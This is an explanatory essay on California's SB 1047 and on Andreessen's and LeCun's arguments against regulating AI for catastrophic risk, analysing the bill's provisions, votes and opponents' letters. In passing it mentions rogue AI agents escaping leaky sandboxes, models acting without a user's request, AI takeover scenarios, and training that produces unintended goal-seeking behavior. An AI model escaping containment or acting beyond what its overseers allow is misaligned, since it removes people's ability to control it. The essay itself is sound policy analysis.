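# AI's record without catastrophe as an argument against regulation: Andreessen, LeCun and the fight over SB 1047

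## SB 1047 and the dispute over unobserved harms

Since 2023, lawmakers have tried to write rules to prevent artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm, meaning mass deaths or enormous damage. Opponents want evidence of such harm before any new law, while supporters reply that evidence of a catastrophe comes too late to be useful. The two sides fought over California's Senate Bill 1047, which the state Legislature passed in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a month later.

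The opponents' simplest argument is that AI has caused no catastrophe so far, so laws against catastrophe are unjustified or premature. This track-record argument covers more than existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of human control over the future. A cyberattack that cut off a state's electricity for weeks would be a catastrophe without threatening human survival. SB 1047, which does not contain the word "extinction", addressed harms of that size.

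### The spring of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and public argument about the dangers of AI followed within months. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks. The third, Yann LeCun of Meta, became one of the best-known critics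 of such warnings. Both the letter and the statement warned about systems that companies might build, and neither cited a catastrophe that had already happened.

Other people, known as accelerationists, thought the danger lay in slowing down. They held that companies should develop AI as fast as possible, with few or no special restrictions. The name comes from "effective accelerationism," or e/acc, an online movement that the physicist Guillaume Verdon co-founded under the pseudonym BasedBeffJezos. Its members regard unrestricted technological progress, and AI above all, as the remedy for poverty, war and climate change, and they call their opponents "doomers" or "decels." The movement found a powerful ally in Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In June 2023 he published an essay arguing that AI would save the world, and in October he published *The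 Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, in which he wrote that any deceleration of AI would cost lives.

Many of the people who later fought SB 1047 would not have called themselves accelerationists. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), which collects the bill's successive texts and the committee analyses, lists registered opponents from the summer of 2024, including Andreessen Horowitz, the California Chamber of Commerce, IBM and dozens of small start-ups.

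### What the final bill required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote the bill. Its co-sponsors (in California, outside groups that back a bill) were Economic Security California Action, the youth organization Encode Justice, and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the group behind the extinction statement. Wiener called it a "reasonable, light-touch bill," according to Fortune (2024).

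The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied only to "covered models," defined as those trained using more than 10^26 computing operations, at a cost of more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company could also create a covered model by fine-tuning an existing one (training it further on additional data), if this used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have reset the computing thresholds every year, while the dollar thresholds would have been adjusted only for inflation.

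In the spring of 2024, no model on the market met these thresholds. According to CalMatters, Encode Justice told legislators that models of this scale "do not yet publicly exist," though the group expected them soon. The bill therefore targeted the next generation of frontier models, the most capable models of their time.

Its central term was "critical harm," which a covered model had to cause or "materially enable." The definition had four parts:

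- a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that someone creates or uses in a way that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carries out or gives precise instructions for;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
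- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill set no number for "mass casualties." It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. These exclusions reflected an idea that recurs in the later debate as "marginal risk," the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools.

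Before training began, a developer would have had to secure the model against theft and tampering, build the capability to shut it down promptly, and adopt a written "safety and security protocol." The protocol would have had to set out a procedure for testing whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In practice, that means dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that would enable serious harm. The protocol would also have had to explain how the tests allowed for later modifications, state the conditions for a shutdown, and be precise enough for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy and show the full one to California's Attorney General on request.

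The shutdown duty was narrower than its nickname, the "kill switch," suggested. A full shutdown meant stopping the model's training and every copy the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had already downloaded. That limit mattered to the makers of open-weight models (usually called "open source" in the 2024 debate), whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify.

Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or enabling critical harm, record its tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, the company could not have released the model. From January 2026 it would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year. A senior executive would have signed an annual statement of compliance, and the company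 would have had 72 hours to report any "safety incident." The theft of model weights or a model acting without a user's request would have counted as an incident even if nobody was harmed, as long as the event demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The state would therefore have collected reports of near misses, which bears on the complaint that nobody has any evidence.

The Attorney General was the primary enforcer and could sue for damages, court orders and civil penalties. The main penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 percent for later violations. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, those limits were about $10 million and $30 million. These penalties applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. The bill also protected employees who reported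 dangers, required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model, and set out plans for a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

### Drafts, votes and the August amendments

BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* reproduces the official history, which has the bill passing every vote before it reached the governor.

| Date (2024) | Step | Vote |
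|---|---|---|
| February 7 | Wiener introduces the bill | |
| April 2 | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9–0 |
| April 23 | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11–0 |
| May 16 | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5–0 |
| May 21 | Full Senate | 32–1 |
| June 18 | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8–0 |
| July 2 | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9–1 |
| August 15 | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11–3 |
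| August 28 | Full Assembly | 48–16 |
| August 29 | Senate agrees to the Assembly's amendments | 30–9 |
| September 29 | Newsom vetoes the bill | |

Opposition to the bill grew over the summer, even though Wiener made it milder in most respects. One senator voted against it in May, and nine voted against the amended version in August.

The bill's text had changed a great deal by then. The draft that the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) analyzed in April centered on a "positive safety determination," a developer's own finding that its model would have no "hazardous capability." Later drafts kept the idea as a "limited duty exemption." The June amendments dropped that exemption and added audits, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*. MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes* adds that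 the amendments focused the bill on very large models and addressed some of open-source developers' concerns about shutdown.

The largest set of concessions came on August 15. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, listed them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Calvin was working for a sponsor and had every reason to present the changes as generous, but the final text bears the list out. The amendments removed:

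- the Frontier Model Division, a new state office that would have overseen developers (an existing agency took over its main tasks);
- the penalty of perjury for false certifications, and with it the bill's only new criminal liability;
- civil penalties for developers whose violations led to neither harm nor imminent risk;
- the duty to give "reasonable assurance" against critical harm, which became a duty to take "reasonable care," the usual standard in negligence law;
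- the duty to specify particular tests before training, which moved to the point of release;
- a rule that developers and cloud providers charge uniform prices.

The new text also permanently exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning someone else's model. Other changes were stricter on developers, moving the start of mandatory audits from 2028 to 2026 and requiring developers to publish their protocols, with redactions.

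The final bill still allowed the Attorney General to sue over an imminent threat to public safety. News coverage sometimes overstated how much the amendments had weakened the bill. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* reported that the Attorney General could now sue only after a catastrophic event, a change the AI company Anthropic had asked for.

Much of the published criticism predates the mid-August amendments. In early July a coalition of business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, objected in a letter reproduced by CalMatters that developers would have to give "reasonable assurance" that a model had no "hazardous capability" or anything close to one. Neither phrase appears in the bill that reached Newsom. The amendments did not so easily resolve the coalition's other complaints, which were mainly about vagueness. Still,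 any objection from before mid-August needs to be checked against the final text.

### Five claims that travel together

Opponents of the bill seldom argued from AI's record alone. They tended to make five claims together, sometimes within one paragraph, and each claim needs a different kind of support.

- No catastrophe has happened. Large numbers of people use AI systems, and no system has yet caused mass deaths or damage on a comparable scale.
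- The feared catastrophe is not a testable hypothesis. Those who predict it have not said what observation would prove them wrong, so the prediction falls outside science.
- Earlier technology panics proved wrong. People expected ruin from one invention after another, the ruin did not come, and the fear of AI belongs to the same family.
- The dangerous systems do not exist yet. Today's models cannot do what the warnings describe, and lawmakers cannot sensibly regulate a machine nobody has built.
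- Existing law already covers the harms. Hacking and killing are crimes whatever tools the culprit uses, and victims can already sue a careless company.

Only the claim that no catastrophe has happened supports a track-record argument in the strict sense, because it alone rests on what AI has and has not done. The comparison with past panics relies on the record of other technologies and of the people who feared them. The complaint about testability does not depend on how long AI has been in use.

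The bill's supporters agreed that some of these claims were true. In the bill's opening findings, the California Legislature cited no past disaster and wrote only that "future development in artificial intelligence" might create novel threats. ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*, a report on the Assembly vote, described attacks on the power grid and help with chemical weapons as things experts thought possible in the future. Encode Justice said that covered models did not yet exist and gave this as one reason to act. In its letter to legislators, the Center for AI Safety quoted METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, on whether systems more capable than GPT-4 could copy themselves or cause catastrophic harm: "it's no longer obvious that they won't be able to." The sponsors appealed to existing law too, as when Calvin defended "reasonable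 care" on the ground that courts already used it. The two sides disagreed over whether any of this gave California a reason to wait.

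## Andreessen's and LeCun's case against regulating for catastrophe

Marc Andreessen and Yann LeCun both oppose laws meant to prevent AI catastrophe, for different reasons. Andreessen thinks a machine cannot have the motives it would need for the worst warnings to come true. LeCun expects very capable machines eventually, but he thinks nobody can write sensible safety rules for them until someone has an idea how to build them. Neither man relies much on the fact that AI has caused no catastrophe so far.

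### Technology panics and the toaster

Andreessen made his case in June 2023 in *Why AI Will Save the World*, which his firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), published on its website. He begins by saying that every important new technology, from electric lighting and cars to radio and the internet, set off a "moral panic" in which people convinced one another that it would destroy society. He regards the fear of AI as the latest case.

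Andreessen also concedes that many new technologies did lead to bad outcomes, so a panic does not prove that there is nothing to fear. He objects that panic inflates what may be a legitimate worry until nobody can deal with it calmly. His list of past panics includes cars, which turned out to be dangerous enough that governments license drivers and set crash standards for manufacturers. The history of such panics therefore cannot settle much about how dangerous AI is, and finding out requires examining AI itself.

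Andreessen calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error." He argues that animals fight to survive because evolution shaped them to, whereas AI is math and code that people build, own and control. "AI doesn't want, it doesn't have goals, it doesn't want to kill you," he writes, because it is not alive. He adds that it will no more come alive than a toaster will.

Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply from another venture capital firm, nominates that sentence for a prize for packing in questionable assumptions. The sentence's weakest step is from "not alive" to "no goals." A guided missile is not alive, but it changes course to follow its target. Safety depends mainly on whether a system acts to bring about some result, and whether its builders intended that result. Developers train a language model until it scores well, rather than writing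 its behavior line by line, and this training can produce behavior nobody intended. Andreessen is right that machines have no evolved urge to fight. LeCun makes that point more carefully when he says, as The Decoder reported in 2023, that intelligence is different from the drive to dominate.

A reader could accept Andreessen's comparison of AI to a toaster and still support SB 1047, because the bill did not depend on machines having desires. When a person uses a model to build a weapon, the motive is the person's. For models acting under little human oversight, the bill's criteria were what the model did and how much damage resulted.

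In *The Dial of Progress*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz offered an explanation for why an investor as able as Andreessen would rest so much on one sentence. He thinks Andreessen sees public debate as a single dial running from less progress to more, so that any talk of AI's dangers also hurts progress in housing and energy. Mowshowitz himself wants more progress in almost every area. His reading is charitable, but it is a guess about Andreessen's motives and doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

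### The demand for a testable hypothesis

Andreessen's objection about method is harder to answer. He calls the case for killer AI unscientific and asks, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" He also asks how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. His complaint is fair against some of the people he criticizes. If a forecaster responds to every year without a disaster by saying it is still to come, no observation can count against the forecast.

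A few weeks later, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, the technology writer Ben Thompson asked Andreessen what testable hypothesis supported his own position. Andreessen pointed to the systems already in use and asked, "Are they seizing control of their computers and declaring themselves emperor of earth?" This argument from AI's track record does not appear in the essay.

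Thompson then asked what could change his mind. Andreessen said he would be alarmed if an AI started doing devious things of its own accord, built its own chip factories, or hired a hitman to kill him. He was partly joking, but he deserves some credit for naming events that someone could observe. Most of them would come very late, though, and lawmakers need a sign that appears before an AI has its own chip factories. Andreessen's broader answer is that engineers build a thing, test it, find the risks and contain them, as they have with every earlier technology. This approach works well as long as the early failures are small.

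Andreessen's question about the danger zone has a better answer now than in June 2023. That September, Anthropic published a policy setting thresholds for dangerous-capability evaluations, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own within a year. Each company picks an ability that a particular catastrophe would require, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. It decides beforehand what test result would be worrying and what extra security and safeguards would then apply. A test can disprove the hypothesis that a model cannot give a novice that help. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because its tests could no longer rule out such help.

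These thresholds answer only part of the objection. A test can show that a model has an ability, but not that anyone will use it or that mass deaths would follow, and no one can test extinction by experiment. Tests can also miss abilities, and a company that sets its own thresholds can change them. SB 1047 would have addressed some of these problems by requiring developers to publish their testing procedures and bring in outside auditors.

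Andreessen also applies his standard unevenly. He ends the essay with what he calls the greatest risk of all, that China will achieve global dominance in AI, but he proposes no test that could falsify this claim or his prediction that AI may bring the most dramatic economic boom in history. Thompson made a similar point, telling Andreessen that he seemed quite ready to believe in drastic change when the change was good.

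### Baptists, Bootleggers and investors

Much of the essay is about motives. Andreessen borrows the economists' story of "Baptists and Bootleggers" from 1920s Prohibition. Baptists wanted alcohol banned because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers profited from the ban by selling liquor illegally. In his AI version, sincere believers call for rules, and companies quietly benefit from having fewer competitors. Andreessen thinks the bootleggers usually win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, the US banking reform of 2010, after which the banks that had been "too big to fail" grew larger. He also counts paid safety researchers as bootleggers and compares the wider movement to an apocalyptic cult. He admits that questioning motives is not enough and that the arguments need an answer.

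*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) collects evidence against the charge that people who warn about AI's dangers are acting out of self-interest. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company ties. More than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, was discussing the danger in 2013, before he worked in the technology industry. In order to speak, Daniel Kokotajlo put about $2 million of equity at risk when he left OpenAI in 2024, and Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in equity when he left Anthropic in September 2026.

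This evidence is enough to dismiss the idea that AI companies invented the danger to sell their products. The survey measures opinion, though, not the risk itself. Alexander's evidence also doesn't refute all of Andreessen's argument, in which the Baptists are sincere and the bootleggers use them anyway. Whether a law protects big companies depends on what it costs and who has to comply, and SB 1047's $100 million threshold exempted nearly every start-up.

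Andreessen has a financial interest in AI himself. Thompson opened their interview by saying he was wary of venture capitalists as guests because they tend to "talk their book," or promote their own investments. Andreessen ends the essay by saying that he and his firm are thrilled to back as many AI builders as they can. a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026) lists posts under his name announcing investments in Cognition and TypeSafe AI, and the firm lobbied against SB 1047. In June 2026, he was still naming regulation among the main barriers to progress in *Beyond P(doom)*, a recorded conversation with Girishankar. If a salary discredits a safety researcher, then Andreessen's investments discredit him too, so it seems better to judge both by their arguments.

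### Laws against misuse

The essay considers five risks and rejects four: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs or cause crippling inequality. Andreessen accepts the fifth, misuse. He writes that there is "no question" AI will make the work of criminals, terrorists and hostile states easier. This is his other large concession, and it covers much of what SB 1047 addressed.

Andreessen proposes two remedies for the misuse of AI. The first is to enforce existing laws. Hacking, bank theft and making a bioweapon are already crimes, and he says he knows of no proposed misuse of AI that would be legal. The second is for the police, the military and security teams to use AI to defend the public.

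Criminal law deters only people who fear prison, and many terrorists and most agents of hostile states do not. It also focuses on the attacker and does little to define what the maker of the tool should have done beforehand. Governments normally use both criminal law and regulation. Bombing people is a crime in the United States, which also licenses the companies that make and sell explosives.

Defensive AI is a stronger answer in some fields than in others. A software company can use a model to find and fix a flaw before an attacker exploits it. Biological defense is slower, since a vaccine takes months to manufacture and distribute even after scientists have designed it. In both fields, defenders do best if they have the model before attackers do. Someone therefore has to find out what the model can do before its release, which SB 1047 would have required.

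Andreessen's last point on misuse is that nobody can ban AI, because it is only math and code, and anyone can learn to build it from free online courses. That is true of AI in general but was not true of the models SB 1047 covered, although cheaper models tend to catch up with expensive ones over time.

### LeCun and the house cat

LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to found AMI Labs, argues from what machines cannot yet do and has never relied on the claim that they cannot have goals. In October 2023 he told the Financial Times that calls to regulate AI were premature because it learned less well than a cat, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn*. Gizmodo's *Meta’s Chief AI Guy Says Don’t Regulate Us* objected that he was ignoring disruption AI had already caused.

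LeCun returned to the cat comparison in May 2024, after a researcher leaving OpenAI wrote about the urgent need to learn to control AI systems much smarter than people. LeCun replied that the field first needed "a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat." Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*, which summarizes his interview with the Wall Street Journal, lists what he thinks a cat has and a language model lacks: a mental model of the physical world, persistent memory, some ability to reason, and a capacity for planning. He blames the way developers train language models, which is to remove words from a text and train the model to fill them in. In *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, he told the podcaster that systems of this type would not acquire common sense about the physical world.

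LeCun argues that current systems are too weak to be a serious threat and that making them bigger will not change that, so a dangerous system would need an invention that nobody has made. Engineers make a machine safe by working on its design, and in his view this system has no design yet, so rules written now would apply to research. He is less opposed to rules for products. TechRadar's *AI is not the problem but regulation might be a big one* reports his view that AI used in an industry such as pharmaceuticals would have to follow that industry's existing rules. In September 2024, while SB 1047 awaited Newsom's decision, he said that many of the bill's supporters were inexperienced and naive about how hard the next steps in AI would be.

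LeCun's case is more careful than Andreessen's, but it holds only while the systems are weak. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* points out that he agrees with many safety researchers that language models of the present kind are uncontrollable, and denies only that they are powerful enough for this to matter. Another limit is that his argument concerns superhuman AI, while SB 1047 also covered less capable systems. A program can help somebody attack a power grid without understanding the physical world as well as a cat does.

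In June 2023 LeCun gave the BBC two further reassurances, which 21st Century Chronicle reprinted. He said a powerful AI would still run in a data center with an off switch, and "if you realise it's not safe you just don't build it." Both are sensible, and SB 1047's rules on shutdown and release would have made something close to each a legal duty. But neither happens automatically, and Meta was releasing open-weight models at the time, which a developer can't switch off once other people have downloaded them.

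### What the jet comparison shows

LeCun's favorite analogy is to the turbojet. He told Fortune (2023) that asking people to discuss AI safety today is like asking people in 1930 about the safety of turbojets, which nobody had yet invented. Turbojets sound frightening, but careful engineering and safety protocols made them one of the most reliable technologies. He used the comparison again in the May 2024 exchange about the cat.

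He is right about how engineers learn. The first jet airliner, the British Comet, entered service in 1952, and in 1954 two of them broke up in the air because of metal fatigue in their pressurized cabins. Nobody in 1930 could have written a test to catch this. Lawmakers who wrote detailed technical tests for a future AI system into law would probably get them wrong in the same way.

But governments regulated aircraft before jets existed. Under a 1926 law, the US federal government licensed pilots and certified planes, so inspectors were already in place when jets arrived and could adopt new tests as engineers learned what to test for. SB 1047 was closer to that law than to a design code for an engine that did not yet exist, since its final version left the choice of tests largely to the developer.

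The timing is also different. The British engineer Frank Whittle applied for a patent on a turbojet in January 1930, and 22 years passed before an airline carried passengers on a jet, which left plenty of time to write rules. SB 1047's first mandatory audits would have come almost two years after Wiener introduced the bill, even if everything went well. If AI capabilities change a great deal in two years, a legislature that waits for the finished design will act too late. The comparison also assumes accidents small enough for an industry to learn from, but the harms SB 1047 named were much larger than a plane crash.

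### LeCun's forecasts in 2026

Much therefore depends on whether LeCun was right about language models. According to a 2023 Fortune headline, he predicted that they were a passing fad, which they were not. In 2025 he said that merely scaling them up would never produce human-level AI (transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*). That forecast is harder to judge because developers now also train models by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check. In July, Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun still considered language models a dead end.

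LeCun spoke in Seoul in October 2026, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had raised the idea of slowing AI development. According to a Korean news report, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that today's AI is not smart enough to control humanity. He also said that, except in mathematics and software development, AI only reproduces knowledge people have already gathered.

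Those are large exceptions. By late 2026 AI had proved famous mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, and it was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. Software matters especially here because cyberattacks and new AI models are both made of it. LeCun may still be right that robots need a different kind of system to cope with the physical world. But within two and a half years of the remark about the cat, two of the abilities most relevant to SB 1047 had gone from weak to very strong.

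LeCun also said in Seoul that progress comes gradually and in many separate fields, so no superhuman AI could suddenly appear. But progress that engineers consider gradual can still be too fast for legislators to keep up with. He added that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, although in 2025 he had called for systems that are safe by design and criticized language models for relying on fine-tuning. He also returned to his comparison with jets, this time saying that developing AI is safer than building jets if there are proper safety standards. Few supporters of SB 1047 would disagree with that, and the dispute is over who sets the standards and whether they are mandatory.

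His other statements that year were about the harm done by the warnings and by restrictions. In May he told Fortune (2026) that predictions of extinction and mass unemployment were "extremely destructive" and that a small proportion of high school students were depressed because of them. That harm matters, but it doesn't affect whether the predictions are true. In June, after the United States blocked foreigners from using two Anthropic models, he compared the decision to banning the printing press (Kitson, 2026, *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*). In the autumn he blamed incidents with rogue AI agents on leaky sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*).

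LeCun also has money at stake. Constantin (2026) noted in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* that LeCun was raising $1 billion for his own venture, and Alexander values LeCun's company, AMI Labs, at $3 billion. AMI Labs is building an alternative to language models, so it gains if investors believe language models have reached their limits. LeCun held that opinion years before he founded the company.

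### An argument from failed predictions

Other writers have since made the argument from past forecasts much more directly than Andreessen did. In September 2026 Marc Hyden published an op-ed for the R Street Institute, *Is AI doomsday another bust?*, which begins with the supposed Mayan prophecy that the world would end in December 2012 and a forecast he attributes to the climate activist Greta Thunberg. Neither came true, and Hyden presents the warnings about AI as the latest in the series. A Daily News column from the same month, *Will AI cause doomsday?*, also compares the fear of AI to centuries of doomsday predictions.

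Such a list shows that people often predict the end of the world and that confident predictions deserve suspicion. But it contains no forecasts about AI, and a failed prediction based on a misread calendar is very weak evidence about whether engineers are right about a machine they helped build. A better list would collect dated predictions by AI safety researchers and count how many failed.

Hyden's conclusion is also milder than his title. He thinks companies should regulate themselves, and he takes it as a good sign that Anthropic caught foreign adversaries trying to use its technology to build weapons. But that case is also evidence that misuse is a real danger and that the public depends on companies choosing to look for it. His main target in Congress is Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, which would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a regulator has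 set safety rules. One can reject that bill and still want developers to test their models and report what they find.

The op-ed quotes one AI forecast with a date. Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, said that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already." Because he said "could," he would not be strictly wrong if this didn't happen, but people will be able to compare his forecast with events at the end of 2027.

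## The campaign against SB 1047 and Newsom's veto

In letters to state officials, companies and trade groups objected mainly to SB 1047's cost, legal liability, vague wording and effect on open-source software. Most opponents did not base their case on AI's record, but a coalition of eight industry and policy groups argued that nobody had observed the harms the bill was meant to prevent. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, made the same argument more carefully. Newsom used some of her language in his veto message, but he said California should not wait for a disaster before acting.

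### Two documents from one firm

Andreessen Horowitz made its case against SB 1047 to start-up founders in June 2024 and to Senator Wiener in August, and the two versions have little in common. The June version, *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024), is an edited podcast interview with Anjney Midha, a general partner at the firm. Midha said legislators were preoccupied with "entirely non-existent concerns" and called the worries about safety "largely science fiction and theoretical." A theoretical danger may still be real, so "non-existent" is a much stronger claim, and he offered little to support it. He granted that AI lets attackers work faster and on a larger scale, but said their methods (targeted scam emails, deepfakes, misinformation) stay the same. He also thought it highly unlikely that a model would go rogue and build weapons of mass destruction, but did not discuss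 people using a model to build them, a danger the bill was aimed at at least as much.

Even in this interview, Midha spent most of his time on computing thresholds, liability and open source, and some of that discussion was confused. The bill's threshold counted the total number of operations used to train a model, not a computer's speed. Yet when his interviewer said that Apple's G4 computer from the 1990s had enough power to count as a national security threat under the bill, Midha called this a great example. At about a billion operations a second, a G4 would have needed roughly three billion years to reach the threshold.

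Chief legal officer Jaikumar Ramaswamy signed the 14-page August letter from a16z (2024). The closest he comes to the track-record argument is the phrase "putative risks." He argues that the bill would cover start-ups, many of which had raised more than $100 million, that officers could face perjury charges over judgment calls, and that terms such as "reasonable assurance" had no clear meaning. He adds that a shutdown mechanism would give hackers a way in. He also objects that, under the Constitution, a state may not burden interstate commerce out of proportion to the local benefit or regulate conduct outside its borders. Like Andreessen, he also appeals to existing criminal law.

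None of these objections depends on whether AI has already caused a catastrophe. Some were good, and the Legislature acted on them two weeks later by removing the perjury penalty and exempting cheap fine-tuning. At least one was mistaken. Ramaswamy counted three existing models as above the bill's threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, but that figure applied only to fine-tuning a model the bill already covered. His claim that the bill created new civil liability is debatable. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* argues that the amended bill mostly spelled out what the existing duty of reasonable care involved.

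The two documents probably differ because they were written for different readers. Midha was urging founders to phone their Assembly members, while Ramaswamy was writing to a lawmaker who could check every claim against the bill's text.

### Letters from companies and trade groups

OpenAI's objection was about who should regulate. In a letter of August 21, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, supported the bill's focus on developing and deploying frontier systems safely (OpenAI, 2024). But he argued that federal agencies with the right expertise should handle chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and that a patchwork of state laws would weaken the United States against China. Kwon thus treated the risks as serious enough for national security officials. He quoted Lofgren on the danger to California's economy but left out what she had written about evidence.

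Meta made a different claim about evidence. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, told Wiener that there were "no existing benchmarks" for the safety testing the bill required. That is a reasonable complaint about a legal duty to test, but it gives no reason to think the models are safe, since a company without good tests cannot rely on a reassuring result.

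Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024) reports Google's warning that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. It also quotes a letter from the start-up incubator Y Combinator and more than 130 founders, who feared that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech." An earlier joint letter, the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, objected to making developers guarantee safety in advance, to the expense, and to the effect on open-source models. In September the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Newsom to veto the bill but agreed that efforts to regulate AI safety were "critical."

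The campaign's plainest appeal to AI's track record is in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), which eight groups signed in late August. Under a heading that calls the harms "entirely theoretical," they wrote that there were "no real-world examples" of anyone misusing a general-purpose AI model to cause mass casualties. That was true, but no model then on the market was large enough for the bill to cover, so the record came from weaker systems than those the bill would regulate. The groups also cited research that language models posed no existential threat to humanity, though supporting SB 1047 did not require believing that they did. Most of the letter was about other matters, beginning with the complaint that the bill regulated how companies develop models instead of how people misuse them.

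### Lofgren's letter and the study she cited

Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on August 7, before the last major amendments. She said the bill was heavily skewed toward "hypothetical existential risks" rather than "demonstrable AI risks" such as misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She said there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models had led to mass casualties or harmful weapons, and asked the Legislature to put the bill aside for further study.

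She also argued that the science of AI safety was in its infancy and that nobody had standard tests for whether a model could cause critical harm. This is in tension with her complaint about missing evidence, because if nobody can test well for a danger, evidence for it will be scarce partly for that reason.

For the sentence about mass casualties, Lofgren cited Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), who had asked a narrower question in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They wanted to know how much open-weight models add to the risk of deliberate misuse, compared with closed models or older tools such as web search. They set out six steps for a complete answer:

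1. Name the threat and the likely attacker.
2. Establish how serious the risk is without open models.
3. Describe the existing defenses.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily new defenses could keep up.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They then checked seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, against these steps and found six incomplete. The study on biological weapons, for example, did not compare what a model provides with what an attacker could find online.

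Kapoor and colleagues concluded that research was insufficient to characterize the marginal risk in most cases, though they warned that a study could be incomplete without being wrong. They worked through two examples themselves, and judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws and considerable for fake sexual images of real people. The low estimate assumed that better models would not greatly shift the balance between attackers and defenders. They set aside scenarios in which AI takes over, and said their method could not account for dangers nobody had thought of.

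Lofgren therefore could not learn from the paper how dangerous the next generation of models would be, and it did not assess the overall risk from closed models, which SB 1047 also covered. In her favor, Kapoor and colleagues noted two recent studies in which language models had not significantly improved access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone. They also warned that developers of open models can hardly take responsibility for what other people do with them, which was another of her objections.

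Their framing caught on. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded a broad consensus on judging the risks of openness by marginal risk. Measuring it has proved harder, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists the added risk of open over closed models as unclear.

### Wiener's reply

Wiener replied to Lofgren on August 11. He wrote that the bill addressed AI that could help create new pathogens or support cyberattacks large enough to shut down the electric grid or the banking system, not "Terminator" scenarios. He noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves named chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as potential threats from their models. He also quoted an expert who had tested one model intensively and thought such tools had gone from useless to quite good within a year.

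He cited no past attacks. His evidence was about growing abilities, and much of it came from interviews and company statements, which are weaker evidence than controlled tests. It was still relevant to a bill about future models, whereas Lofgren's point about past casualties was hardly relevant.

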